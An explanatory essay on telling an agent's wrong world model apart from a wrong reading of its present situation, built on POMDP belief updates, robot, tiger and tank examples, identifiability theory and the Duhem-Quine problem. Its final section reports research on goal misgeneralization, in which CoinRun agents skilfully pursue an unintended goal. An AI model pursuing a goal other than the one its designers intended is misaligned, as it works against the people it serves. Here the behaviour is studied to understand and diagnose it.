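# Telling apart a wrong world model from a wrong reading of the present situation

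## How an agent can be wrong about the world or about its present situation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions, such as a warehouse robot, a program that books flights, or a person. Its choices depend on two kinds of belief, where a belief is any information the agent stores or computes and then acts on, whether or not it has a mind. Some beliefs are about how the world works, such as how far a robot slides when it brakes on wet tiles, or how often its camera registers a shut door as open. Others are about the agent's present situation, such as whether the door in front of it is open. An agent can be wrong about either, and either mistake can cause the same accident.

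An agent can have complete knowledge of how the world works but not of its present situation, or the reverse. Alex, whose online notes follow Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, illustrates this with solitaire and a new computer game. A solitaire player knows every rule but cannot see the face-down cards. A new player of the computer game may see the whole map but not know what the buttons do.

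### The parts of an agent

The *state* is the set of facts about the present situation that affect what happens next. For a robot in a corridor, it includes the robot's position and speed, whether the door is open, and whether the floor is wet. It doesn't include the colour of the walls unless that affects what happens next. The agent's *actions* are what it can do, such as drive, brake, push or look again. Its *goal* is what it tries to achieve, which engineers usually write as a reward, a number for each outcome.

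The agent's *transition model* consists of its beliefs about how actions and events change the state. For example, a robot might believe that pushing a shut door opens it four times out of five. The agent's *observation model*, which textbooks also call the sensor model, consists of its beliefs about how the state produces sensor readings. Alex notes that when a camera gets wet, droplet-shaped objects appear in the picture. An agent whose observation model lacks that fact will mistake the droplets for things in the room.

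The *world model* is these two models together with the base rates the agent has learned, such as how many doors in this building are usually open. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses "model of a world" more broadly, to cover the state at a particular time as well as the dynamics. The narrower sense leaves out the present state so that the two errors can have separate names. The agent's *belief state* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible present states, given everything it has observed so far.

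### The POMDP and the belief update

The standard formal model that includes all of these parts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot sometimes turns too far or fails to move when it tries to, and a corridor can look like a corner to its sensors. It therefore has to keep updating an estimate of where it is, and that estimate has to include more than its single best guess. For example, the robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it kept only one of these possibilities, it would have no reason to go and read a sign on the wall to find out which floor it is on.

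"Partially observable" means that the agent gets readings but never the state itself. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, justifies the extra difficulty of working with partially observable Markov decision processes on the grounds that "the real world is one".

In symbols, a POMDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

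- S is the set of possible states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can expect over time, usually counting later rewards for less. It cannot look up s, so it works from its belief state b, where b(s) is the probability it gives to s. After each action a and observation o it computes a new belief state b′:

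b′(s′) = α · O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum on the right of the formula predicts the agent's next state by combining where the action leads from each state the agent might have been in, weighted by the probability of that earlier state. Of the two models, this step uses only the transition model. The factor O, which comes from the observation model, then corrects the prediction by raising the weight of states in which the actual reading was likely and lowering the weight of the others. The constant α rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

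Kaelbling and colleagues run the update on a row of four squares, with a goal on the third. The other three look identical. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west. If there is no square in that direction, the robot stays where it is. It starts out equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.1 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief for square 4 rises to 0.736. The robot has never seen the goal, but it can work out roughly where it is by using its two models to combine its moves with what it saw after each one.

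All of this depends on the models being right. Kaelbling and colleagues say explicitly that the belief state gives the true probabilities because correct observation and transition models produced it. An agent with such models can be unlucky, but its confidence is right on average. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, object that a complete description of the dynamics is often hard to obtain. They list uncertainty about the current state separately from uncertainty about the dynamics, but their method treats the unknown dynamics as part of the hidden state, which can make the two errors look like one.

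### One collision, several causes

Robotics courses often teach the belief update using the example of a door. In the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a robot's camera reports "open" for 60% of open doors and 20% of shut ones. If the robot starts at even odds, one "open" report raises its belief that the door is open to 0.75. If the robot then pushes the door, and a push opens a shut door with probability 0.8, the transition model alone raises the belief to 0.95. A second "open" report raises it to about 0.98.

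Suppose a simpler camera is right 90% of the time, whether the door is open or shut, and the robot again starts from even odds. The camera reports "open". The weight for an open door is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the weight for a shut door is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives a belief of 0.9 that the door is open. The robot drives on whenever this belief is at least 0.8 and otherwise stops to look again, so it drives on, and it collides with something. Its log shows the report, the belief of 0.9 and the decision to drive, but at least three different histories fit those entries.

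In one case, the camera was working properly but the door was shut. If a door is equally likely to be open or shut, one in ten "open" reports from such a camera is false, and the robot received one of these. Its beliefs about doors and cameras in general were all true, and 0.9 was the right probability given its evidence, so it was wrong only about whether this door was open.

In another case, the lens is scratched and the camera is now right only 60% of the time, but the robot still assumes 90%. The same calculation with 60% gives 0.30 against 0.20, so the robot's belief should have been 0.6 and it should have stopped. When it drives at doors after a single "open" report, four in ten will be shut, but it expects only one in ten to be. With this camera it would need four "open" reports in a row to get past 0.8, even if the errors were independent. They may not be, because a scratch that always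 falls across the same part of the picture may produce the same mistake every time.

Wrong starting odds would do similar damage. If only one door in ten in this building is open, a single report of an open door from a working camera justifies a belief of 0.5 that the door is open. A robot that still assumes even odds has the wrong base rate, and the base rate is also part of its world model.

In the remaining history, the robot correctly believed that the door was open and the floor was wet. It meant to brake just beyond the doorway, where the corridor turns. But it assumed that it could stop within one metre on any floor, when it needs two on a wet one, and it slid into the far wall. The robot had read the state correctly, so the error was in its transition model. If it had known that water doubles its stopping distance but believed this floor was dry, the same skid would have come from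 a mistake about the present situation.

Kaelbling and colleagues explain their method with a problem that shows how much an agent can lose by misjudging a sensor. The agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points for opening the right door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent starts at even odds, the best long-run policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, at which point it is about 97% sure where the tiger is. If listening is only 65% reliable, the best policy is to wait for a lead of five.

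Suppose an agent believes that what it hears is 85% accurate, when the true figure is 65%. It calculates correctly from that belief, so at a lead of two it is 97% sure and opens a door, though the evidence supports only about 78%. It meets the tiger more than one time in five and loses nearly 15 points per opening on average, where it expects to gain nearly 7.

### World-model errors and state errors

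A *world-model error* is a false belief about how the world works, which carries over from one situation to the next. A *state error* is a false belief about the present situation, whatever caused the belief. When beliefs come in degrees, "false" can mean that the agent puts most of its probability on a state other than the actual one.

Beliefs about sensors are hard to classify because a sensor is itself part of the present situation. It is simplest to count an error about a sensor's reliability as a world-model error, and the false belief it produces about the present as a state error. The robot with the scratched lens makes both. Its 90% figure for the sensor's reliability affects how it reads every door, while its belief that this door is open concerns only this door. If the door happens to be open, the robot rolls through and has made no state error, but the world-model error remains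 and will eventually show up when the robot comes to a shut door.

One can therefore check a belief about the present against the facts (whether the door was open) and against the evidence (what probability the reading supported). The unlucky robot's belief fails only the first check, while the belief of the robot with the scratched lens and a shut door in front of it fails both.

An error in the transition model can also cause an error in the state estimate. A robot that uses dead reckoning estimates its position only from its own movements. *Acting with Reasoning* mentions that a slipping wheel, or one whose diameter is not exactly right, makes this estimate drift until it is useless. If the robot is consistently wrong by a small amount about how far each turn of the wheel moves it, the error in its estimated position grows large over many turns.

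A state error can also outlast the situation that caused it. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat agents built on language models as POMDP agents. In their example, an agent calls an outside software service several times and gets no answer. The service may be down for good, or it may be temporarily limiting requests. The failed calls don't show which, so the service's condition is a hidden state. Many memory systems nonetheless store a single conclusion, "API X failed". The agent then avoids the service in later sessions, so it never makes the call that would prove the note wrong. A false belief about the service's state at one time has become, in effect, a false rule about the service. Liao and colleagues propose storing the rival explanations together, each with its own probability.

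Some developers now build this split into their agents' reasoning. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models that take in images and text to write down an estimate of the current state and a prediction of the next one before acting. Across five kinds of task, including box-pushing puzzles and robot manipulation, agents trained to do both scored 0.76 overall, compared with 0.67 for agents free to reason in any form and 0.28 for agents that did not reason. The comparison shows that the division is useful, but not that the two errors are different in nature. *VAGEN* also does not separate out the observation model. The agent goes straight from picture to description, so a wrong description could reflect a poor picture or a mistaken idea of what such pictures mean. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), an agent also infers from the observed change which action must have caused it,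 and compares that with the action it actually took. A mismatch shows that there is an error, but either kind could produce it.

### Right beliefs, bad behaviour

An agent can also have sound beliefs and still do harm because its goal is wrong or its conduct is careless. In the tiger problem, with one decision left and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door, opening a door beats listening only when the agent is more than 90% sure the tiger isn't behind it. If the penalty is only 10, the threshold drops to 45%, so the agent will open a door at even odds without listening first. The agent is right about the odds, but whoever set the penalty chose the wrong value, and improving the agent's hearing won't correct that.

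An agent can also be careless, acting badly even when its beliefs are correct. A robot may correctly believe that a door is open with probability 0.6, have a rule that tells it to stop below 0.8, and drive on anyway. Or it may skip a second look that had no downside. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how learned world models lead to unsafe decisions, similarly separates prediction from evaluation, because an incorrect forecast is a different failure from an unsafe choice among forecasts. In practice, the failures occur together. In the survey's example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path as a result, chooses that path, and then reacts too late to stop. Such a collision involves a state error early on and an execution error at the end.

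The cause matters because a repair for one cause can be useless or harmful for another. After the unlucky reading, the robot's models need no change. If its engineers respond by telling it that the camera is right only 60% of the time, it will wait for four "open" reports at doors where one was enough. If they find one crash in ten intolerable, a second look is a better fix, because two independent "open" reports from the sound camera justify a belief of nearly 0.99. With the scratched lens, a second look makes matters worse, because the robot becomes 99% sure on evidence that supports 69%. It needs a new lens or the true accuracy figure for the old one. Neither would have helped on the wet floor, where the braking distance was wrong. Better brakes and a better camera also won't stop a robot from breaking doors if it considers a broken door acceptable for the sake of a fast delivery.

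## Whether the two errors differ in kind

A robot that misjudges its camera and a robot that misjudges a door are both wrong about something they cannot see directly. One might conclude that the line between world-model errors and state errors is only bookkeeping, a choice about where to write down an unknown. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any unknown rule is equivalent to a hidden constant, which one can add to the state.
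2. An ideal Bayesian agent, meaning one that revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, updates its beliefs about rules and its beliefs about the present in the same way.
3. So nothing separates the two errors. An agent with a false belief about a rule is just wrong about one more part of its situation.

Both premises hold under conditions that engineers can often meet. The conclusion doesn't follow from them, but it is closer to the truth than it may seem, because in some problems no amount of the available evidence can distinguish an error about a rule from an error about the present situation.

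### Writing a rule into the state

The idea of treating unknown rules as hidden states goes back to control engineering in the 1960s, as Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) recount in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an agent can see its state but does not know how likely each action is to have each effect. It can treat those probabilities as extra, hidden parts of the state. According to *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018), adding the unknown parameters to the state turns the problem into a POMDP.

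Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, extended this to agents that cannot see the physical state either. In their model, the *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*, each possible state combines the physical state s with two tables of counts. The table φ holds the number of times each action has led from one state to another. The table ψ holds the number of times each reading has followed each action and resulting state. Both tables start with some invented counts, which express what the agent believes before it has any evidence. Dividing a count by its row total gives a probability:

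P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a, s′) / Σₓ φ(s, a, x)

The sum runs over every state x that could have followed. The same division in ψ gives the probability of each reading, so the tables serve as the transition and observation models.

For example, suppose a robot at a shut door doesn't know how often a push opens one. It starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so it expects a push to work half the time. It pushes but cannot see the result directly, so it keeps two possibilities: the door is open and the counts are 2 successes and 1 failure, or the door is shut and the counts are 1 success and 2 failures. A camera that is right 90% of the time then reports "open". The robot now gives the first possibility a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Its estimate that a push will open the next shut door is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63.

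If the report was false, the robot is wrong about the state of this door. The same misreading has also shifted a rule in the wrong direction, because the robot raised its estimate of how well pushing works when it should have lowered it to 1/3.

The enlarged problem is still a POMDP, as *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) confirms, and its state space is finite if the number of steps is finite. The ordinary belief update therefore works on it unchanged.

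### One update for the door and the camera

The scratched lens gives an easy check of the premise about updating. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether its camera is sound and right 90% of the time, or scratched and right 60% of the time. It gives even odds to the camera being scratched and to the door being open. It looks at the same door twice, getting a report each time, and the camera's errors are independent. After each report, the same calculation revises the probabilities of all four combinations of camera condition and door position.

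| Door and camera | Before | After one "open" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, sound | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Shut, sound | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Open, scratched | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Shut, scratched | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

After one "open" report, the robot's belief that the door is open has risen to 0.75, but its belief that the camera is sound is still 0.5, because a sound camera and a faulty one were equally likely to report "open". After a second "open" report, its belief that the door is open is 0.87 and its belief that the camera is sound is 0.61. If the second report had been "shut", these beliefs would have been 0.5 and 0.27. The robot learns about the door and the camera from the same reports, without needing to know which belief is about a rule.

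### A gauge that cannot tell a rule from a level

In this example the reports carried some information about the camera. There are also problems in which the evidence leaves a rule and a state permanently entangled. Suppose liquid drains from a tank so that its level at time t is

x(t) = x0 · exp(−kt)

where x0 is the starting level and k is the drain rate. A gauge displays y = c·x, where c is the gauge's gain, the number of units it displays for each unit of true level. The agent sees the display but doesn't know k, c or x0. The drain rate belongs to its transition model and the gain to its observation model, while the starting level is a fact about the present situation.

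Combining the two equations gives y(t) = c·x0·exp(−kt), and taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln y = ln(c·x0) − kt

The slope of the line gives k, and its height at the start gives the product c·x0. The readings depend on c and x0 only through this product. If the gauge shows 8, 4 and 2 at hourly intervals, k is ln 2, or about 0.69 per hour, and the product is 8. A gain of 1 with an initial level of 8 fits these readings exactly, and so does a gain of 2 with an initial level of 4.

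Suppose the gain is really 2 but the agent assumes it is 1. The agent then has a world-model error about the gauge and a state error about the level, and the two cancel in every reading, so it correctly predicts that the display will show 1 after another hour. Ross and colleagues point out that when several parameter values explain the data equally well, an agent may never find the true one, but any of them is good enough for predicting future observations. That is little help if the agent needs to know the level itself. If a pump needs a level of at least 3 to run safely, this agent will switch it on after one hour, believing the level is 4 when it is really 2.

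Bayesian updating doesn't help here. Suppose the agent starts by giving 90% probability to a gain of 1 and 10% to a gain of 2, and considers levels of 4 and 8 equally likely. After the display shows 8, it is 90% sure that the gain is 1 and the level is 8. It will stay 90% sure after a thousand more readings of the draining tank, because both explanations predict all of them. Its beliefs about the gain and the level have also become a single belief, and there is no good answer to whether it is wrong about the gauge or about the tank.

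The agent can settle the question with one calibration reading, taken in a container whose level it knows to be 3. If the display shows 3, the gain is 1 and the tank started at 8. If it shows 6, the gain is 2 and the tank started at 4.

### Identifiability, observability and symmetry

A parameter is *identifiable*, and a state is *observable*, if the available observations are enough to recover it. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (Villaverde, 2018) treats identifiability as a special case of observability. Villaverde adds the parameters to the state as quantities that never change, then checks whether the observations are enough to recover the enlarged state. This is the same bookkeeping used in robotics, applied to models of physiology.

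The test is to change each unknown slightly and see how the output and its rates of change respond. In the gauge example, raising the level by 1% raises the display, the speed at which it falls and every higher derivative by 1%. Raising the gain by 1% has the same effect. Changing the drain rate, k, alters the speed but not the current display, so its effect is distinct. These effects can be written as the columns of a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent columns. Here the rank is 2, but recovering all three unknowns would require a rank of 3. Deleting the column for k lowers the rank, which shows that k is identifiable. Deleting the column for the gain or for the level leaves the rank at 2, so neither can be recovered on its own.

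Villaverde applies the test to a model of blood sugar with three states and five unknown parameters. The measurements cover glucose and the mass of the cells that secrete insulin, but not insulin itself. The rank is 7, one less than the number of unknowns. Halving the body's sensitivity to insulin and doubling the rate at which the cells secrete it leaves both measured curves exactly the same but doubles the predicted insulin level. Someone who picks the wrong sensitivity will therefore also be wrong about how much insulin is in the blood. Measuring glucose more often or for longer cannot help, because the ambiguity comes from the equations, not noise.

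The confusion gets worse when glucose is the only measurement. In the same model, if a patient's sensitivity to insulin halves, the insulin level and the mass of secreting cells can both double over some months, and glucose then responds to a meal just as it did before. *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability* (Villaverde and Banga, 2018) shows that the glucose readings cannot distinguish this real change in the body from a modeller's inability to determine the parameters. The paper lists three remedies, which also work for the gauge. For the gauge, one can combine the inseparable quantities and estimate only their product, c·x0; measure something else, such as the level with a dipstick; or determine the parameter separately, with the calibration reading.

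A recent theorem describes exactly what observations can recover in models of this type. It uses *parameter-state symmetries*, which are continuous changes of parameters and states together that preserve the form of the equations and every observed output at every moment. For the gauge, multiplying the gain by any positive number and dividing the level by the same number is such a symmetry. Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues (2026), in *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries*, proved that a parameter, a state or a combination of the two is locally identifiable if and only if every such symmetry leaves it unchanged. "Locally" means that the observations distinguish the true value from nearby values, though perhaps not from distant ones. The theorem assumes noise-free measurements, and no more can be recovered from real data than from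 those.

This is the best support the bookkeeping argument has. For the gauge, the quantities that survive every symmetry are k and c·x, a rule and a mixture of a rule and a state. The other rule, c, and the state, x, do not survive. The line that the evidence can draw therefore runs between what is recoverable and what isn't, and it cuts across the line between rules and states. (An observer who tries to work out an agent's beliefs from its behaviour has a similar problem, with the agent's goal as a further unknown.)

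The two errors are not always entangled, though. An agent can be thoroughly wrong about a rule without being wrong about the state. Villaverde also considers splitting an identifiable parameter into a sum of two. If the tank has two leaks with rates k1 and k2, the agent can learn only their total from the readings. But once it knows the gain, it knows the level at every moment, however the total divides between the leaks.

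### Rules persist

The enlarged state still contains the distinction, because the parts that describe the model are held constant while the parts that describe the situation, such as levels and doors, can change. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) treats the transition function as a hidden variable but assumes that it does not change over time. Likewise, when Villaverde adds parameters to the state, he sets their rate of change to zero.

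This effect appears when the robot with the doubtful camera drives to another door after its two "open" reports. Its belief about the old door doesn't apply there, so its belief that the new door is open starts at 0.5, while its belief that the camera is sound stays at 0.61. One "open" report then raises its belief that the new door is open to 0.78, compared with 0.75 when it knew less about the camera. The update formula treats beliefs about the door and the camera the same way, but only the belief about the camera carries over to the new door.

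Persistence across situations therefore distinguishes a world-model error. Because a rule persists, evidence about it can accumulate over situations that have nothing else in common. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) discusses a small model that illustrates this, with a constant state x and an unknown parameter θ. One reading gives x directly, and another equals θx + θ². Suppose θ is 2. In a run where x is 1, the second reading is 6, which fits θ = 2 but also θ = −3. In a run where x is 2, the second reading is 8, which fits θ = 2 or θ = −4. Each run alone leaves two candidates, but because θ is the same in both runs while x differs, the two together leave only θ = 2.

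Repetition doesn't always help. If someone refills the tank a hundred times, every run gives the agent only the product of the gain and that day's starting level. Doubling the gain and halving all hundred levels would fit the data just as well. After one calibration, however, the agent can read every later fill correctly. Measuring one day's level with a dipstick would help after the next refill only if the agent used the measurement to work out the gain and stored the gain.

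A defender of the bookkeeping argument can correctly reply that persistence comes in degrees. Gauges drift, lenses get scratched and brakes wear down, so beliefs about them go out of date. Some facts about the present, such as the position of a load-bearing wall, last longer than any of these. A robot that wrongly believes there is a doorway in that wall will hit it on every trip, much as a bad rule would make it repeat a mistake.

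The range of situations a belief applies to is therefore a better measure than how long something lasts. A belief about how wet floors affect braking applies to wet floors in general, including ones the robot has never visited, while a belief about one wall applies only near that wall. A floor plan works almost like a rule for a robot that only ever operates in one building, but is part of the present situation for a robot that serves a hundred. The difference between the errors thus depends partly on what counts as a new situation, and some cases will be borderline. It isn't arbitrary, though, because once the robot's task is fixed, it is clear for most of its beliefs which kind of error a mistake would be.

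### Rules that the agent has not considered

An agent can turn an unknown rule into a hidden constant only if it knows the rule's form. The gauge agent doesn't know the gain, but it assumes that the display is proportional to the level. Suppose the gauge instead adds a fixed offset and displays y = x + 1. As the level falls through 8, 4, 2 and 1, the display shows 9, 5, 3 and 2. No single drain rate fits these numbers, because the display falls by a smaller fraction at each step. An agent that attributes the mismatch to noise will settle on the rate that fits best. When the tank is empty, the display still shows 1, and an agent that believes the gain is 1 will conclude that some liquid is left.

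Bayesian learning comes with no guarantee when the agent never considered an offset, because such an agent gives the true model no probability. Ross and colleagues state that, for well-behaved families of models, beliefs converge on the true parameter as long as the agent starts with some probability on every neighbourhood of it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a performance guarantee for one learning method that similarly requires the agent to give the true model some probability from the start, a condition they call a "grain of truth".

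A designer can add the offset to the state as one more constant, but this works only for faults that somebody has thought of. The bookkeeping argument therefore covers only the agent's ignorance about which possibility on its list is true.

This objection limits the argument but does not restore the distinction between the two errors, because an agent's list of possible states can be incomplete too. The tank might have a second chamber that the agent knows nothing about. An incomplete list also does not always make an agent fail. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) tested an agent on a sequence of mushrooms from a real dataset. The agent gained 5 points for eating an edible mushroom, lost 15 for eating a poisonous one, and got nothing for leaving one alone. About 52% were edible, so eating them indiscriminately would lose an average of more than 4 points per mushroom.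 The agent assumed that mushrooms fall into clusters with similar features, which was not how the data had arisen. It still gained points overall, even when it began with no examples.

### Agents that are not ideal

The premise that beliefs about rules and beliefs about the present update in the same way applies to an ideal agent, which would need more computation than any real agent has. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that the number of combined states an agent might reach grows as the number of physical states raised to the power of the number of steps. With ten physical states and six steps, that is a million. Real agents therefore take shortcuts, and these can make the results depend on which unknowns the designer labelled as rules.

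Guez and colleagues describe an agent in the middle of a corridor that knows there is a reward at one end but not which end. They treat this as uncertainty about the model, with two possible worlds that have different reward rules. Thompson sampling, a common shortcut, picks one of the possible models at random at each step, in proportion to its probability, and acts as though it were true. Since nothing in the corridor reveals where the reward is, the agent chooses a direction at random at every step and wanders back and forth. If each end is 10 steps away, it takes 100 steps on average to reach either one. An ideal agent would pick a direction and reach that end in 10.

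One could equally well describe the reward's location as a fact about the present, like which of two doors the tiger is behind. An ordinary POMDP planner would then walk to one end and, if it found nothing, to the other. The unknown is the same in both descriptions, so an ideal agent would behave the same way under either. But an agent that uses one method for uncertain rules and another for uncertain states would behave differently depending on the description.

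Trained neural networks have this kind of division built in. A language model holds most of its beliefs about how things work in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Most of its beliefs about the present situation come from its context, the text and readings it receives while it works. The two kinds of error are therefore usually corrected in different ways. A new reading can correct a state error within seconds and then disappear when the session ends, whereas a change to the weights affects every later session.

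Whether information is stored in the weights or given in the prompt corresponds only loosely to whether it describes general rules or the present situation. A person can explain the rules of an invented card game in a prompt, and the model can then play by rules that are nowhere in its weights. The weights also contain many facts that were current during training, such as who holds a public office. When someone new takes office, the model has a state error in its weights. Where an error is stored is therefore good evidence about how a correction would have to reach it, but doesn't settle which kind of error it is.

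### Neptune and Mercury

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science, described the same difficulty in the early twentieth century. He argued that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, including assumptions about the surroundings and how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which.

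The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. In his example, someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street goes to look and sees none. They could give up that belief, or they could decide that they are on a different street, that they were wrong about what brick looks like, or even that they are hallucinating. In the vocabulary of agents, the first two changes revise the belief state, and the third revises the observation model.

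The orbit of Uranus shows how hard the choice can be in practice. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers could have blamed the laws, but John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier instead doubted the assumption that there were only seven planets. Each calculated where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the calculated position. The laws were accurate enough, and the mistake was about how many planets there were.

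Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, shifts slightly faster than Newton's laws allow. Astronomers tried the repair that had worked for Uranus and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but there was no such planet. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's account of gravity, explained the shift without another planet, so the error was in Newton's laws rather than in the list of bodies.

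At first, astronomers couldn't tell from the form of the anomalies that one called for a new planet and the other for new laws. An unseen planet's mass and orbit are hidden constants, so an astronomer who never questioned Newton could have gone on adjusting them indefinitely. The enlarged state has the same weakness, since general relativity was not on anyone's list of candidates when the search for Vulcan began. Other kinds of evidence eventually separated the cases. Astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope but never found Vulcan. General relativity also had to be right about every other orbit and about starlight passing close to the Sun, which an extra planet would not have explained. Neptune's existence is not a law, even though it has been in its orbit for billions of years, because it is a fact about one body, while a law of gravity applies to all bodies.

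In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher Larry Laudan argues that people draw too much from Duhem's point, because a belief can be logically compatible with the evidence and still be unreasonable. Someone determined to keep believing in Vulcan could have supposed after each failed search that the planet was smaller, denser and darker, but the belief would have become less and less plausible. This is a good answer for Mercury, but it helps less with the gauge, where a gain of 1 and a gain of 2 fit the readings equally well without any contrivance. Only prior knowledge or a new kind of measurement can favour one of them.

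According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine held that people prefer to change their beliefs as little as they can, and to change the ones that matter least to the rest. A general rule supports many other beliefs and a guess about one unseen object supports few, so people tend to question their reading of the present situation before they question the rules. This is usually sensible, because a rule that has worked in thousands of cases has a lot of evidence behind it. Astronomers were right to explain Uranus's unexpected motion by an unseen planet, but wrong when they tried the same explanation for Mercury, whose motion required a new theory of gravity.

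The habit also makes world-model errors harder to notice, because each failure can have its own explanation. A robot that trusts its scratched camera can put each crash down to bad luck, which is a reasonable guess for any single crash. But if 8 of the camera's last 20 "open" reports were false, a camera that was right 90% of the time would make at least that many errors in fewer than one in 2,000 runs of 20 reports.

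## Goal misgeneralization: wrong goal, wrong rule or wrong reading

An outside observer trying to explain an agent's mistake may also not know what the agent is trying to do. This matters most when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure.

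Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. An agent trained on a reward R may earn little of it in a setting unlike those it trained in. This is *goal misgeneralization* if the agent still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward, R′, and a *capability failure* if it no longer does anything sensible.

The words "appears to" matter because the definition describes how the behaviour looks from outside. An agent with the right goal but a false belief can look the same as one with the wrong goal.

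### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

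An agent running to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its raw score can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent that always headed right collected it in 55.5%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the original experiment, found that varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to later collect coins wherever they were.

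In slides about their work, Langosco and colleagues use the same game to illustrate a capability failure. They change the picture's contrast, which corrupts what the agent sees. The level is unchanged, and the agent's goal may be too, but the agent can no longer tell what is in front of it. When they move the coin instead, the agent clearly sees the platforms and enemies correctly, so if it misreads anything, it misreads only the coin.

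The paper also gives a computable version of the definition. It compares how well two hypotheses explain an agent's path: that the agent was heading for some goal, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. If the agent scores badly and the goal hypothesis fits better, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. The researchers tried this with a simulated agent on a grid. When the agent went to the place where its target used to be, the calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. When it wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. However, an agent that wanted to reach the target and believed the target had not moved would take the same path as an agent that wanted to reach the old place.

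### Three explanations of one failure

The CoinRun agent may have had a wrong goal, a wrong rule or a wrong reading. These explanations make different predictions about what else the agent would do. (To say that an agent "wants" something here means only that its actions are directed at it.)

If the agent has a *wrong goal*, it aims to reach the end of the level and has never aimed to get the coin. All its beliefs may be true. It should then run past a coin it has correctly registered, and finding no coin at the end should make no difference to it.

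If the agent has a *wrong rule*, it wants the coin but believes that coins are always at the end of the level. This was true of every level it trained on and became false only when the researchers changed the levels. The agent should still take a coin it sees in the middle of a level, because seeing one there refutes the rule. If it reaches the end and finds no coin, it should look elsewhere.

If the problem is a *wrong reading*, the agent's goal is to get the coin wherever it is, but it does not detect this one. Langosco and colleagues suggest this when they write that an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". In training, the coin was always beside a wall, so the network may have learned to detect only a coin beside a wall. If so, the agent should stop for a coin in the middle of a level if a wall is added next to it, and nothing inside the network should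 indicate where a coin without a wall is.

| What to check | Wrong goal | Wrong rule | Wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin in plain sight in mid-level | Passes it | Takes it | Passes it |
| No coin at the end of the level | Does not look for one | Looks elsewhere | Looks elsewhere |
| Position of the moved coin inside the network | May be there | There | Missing |

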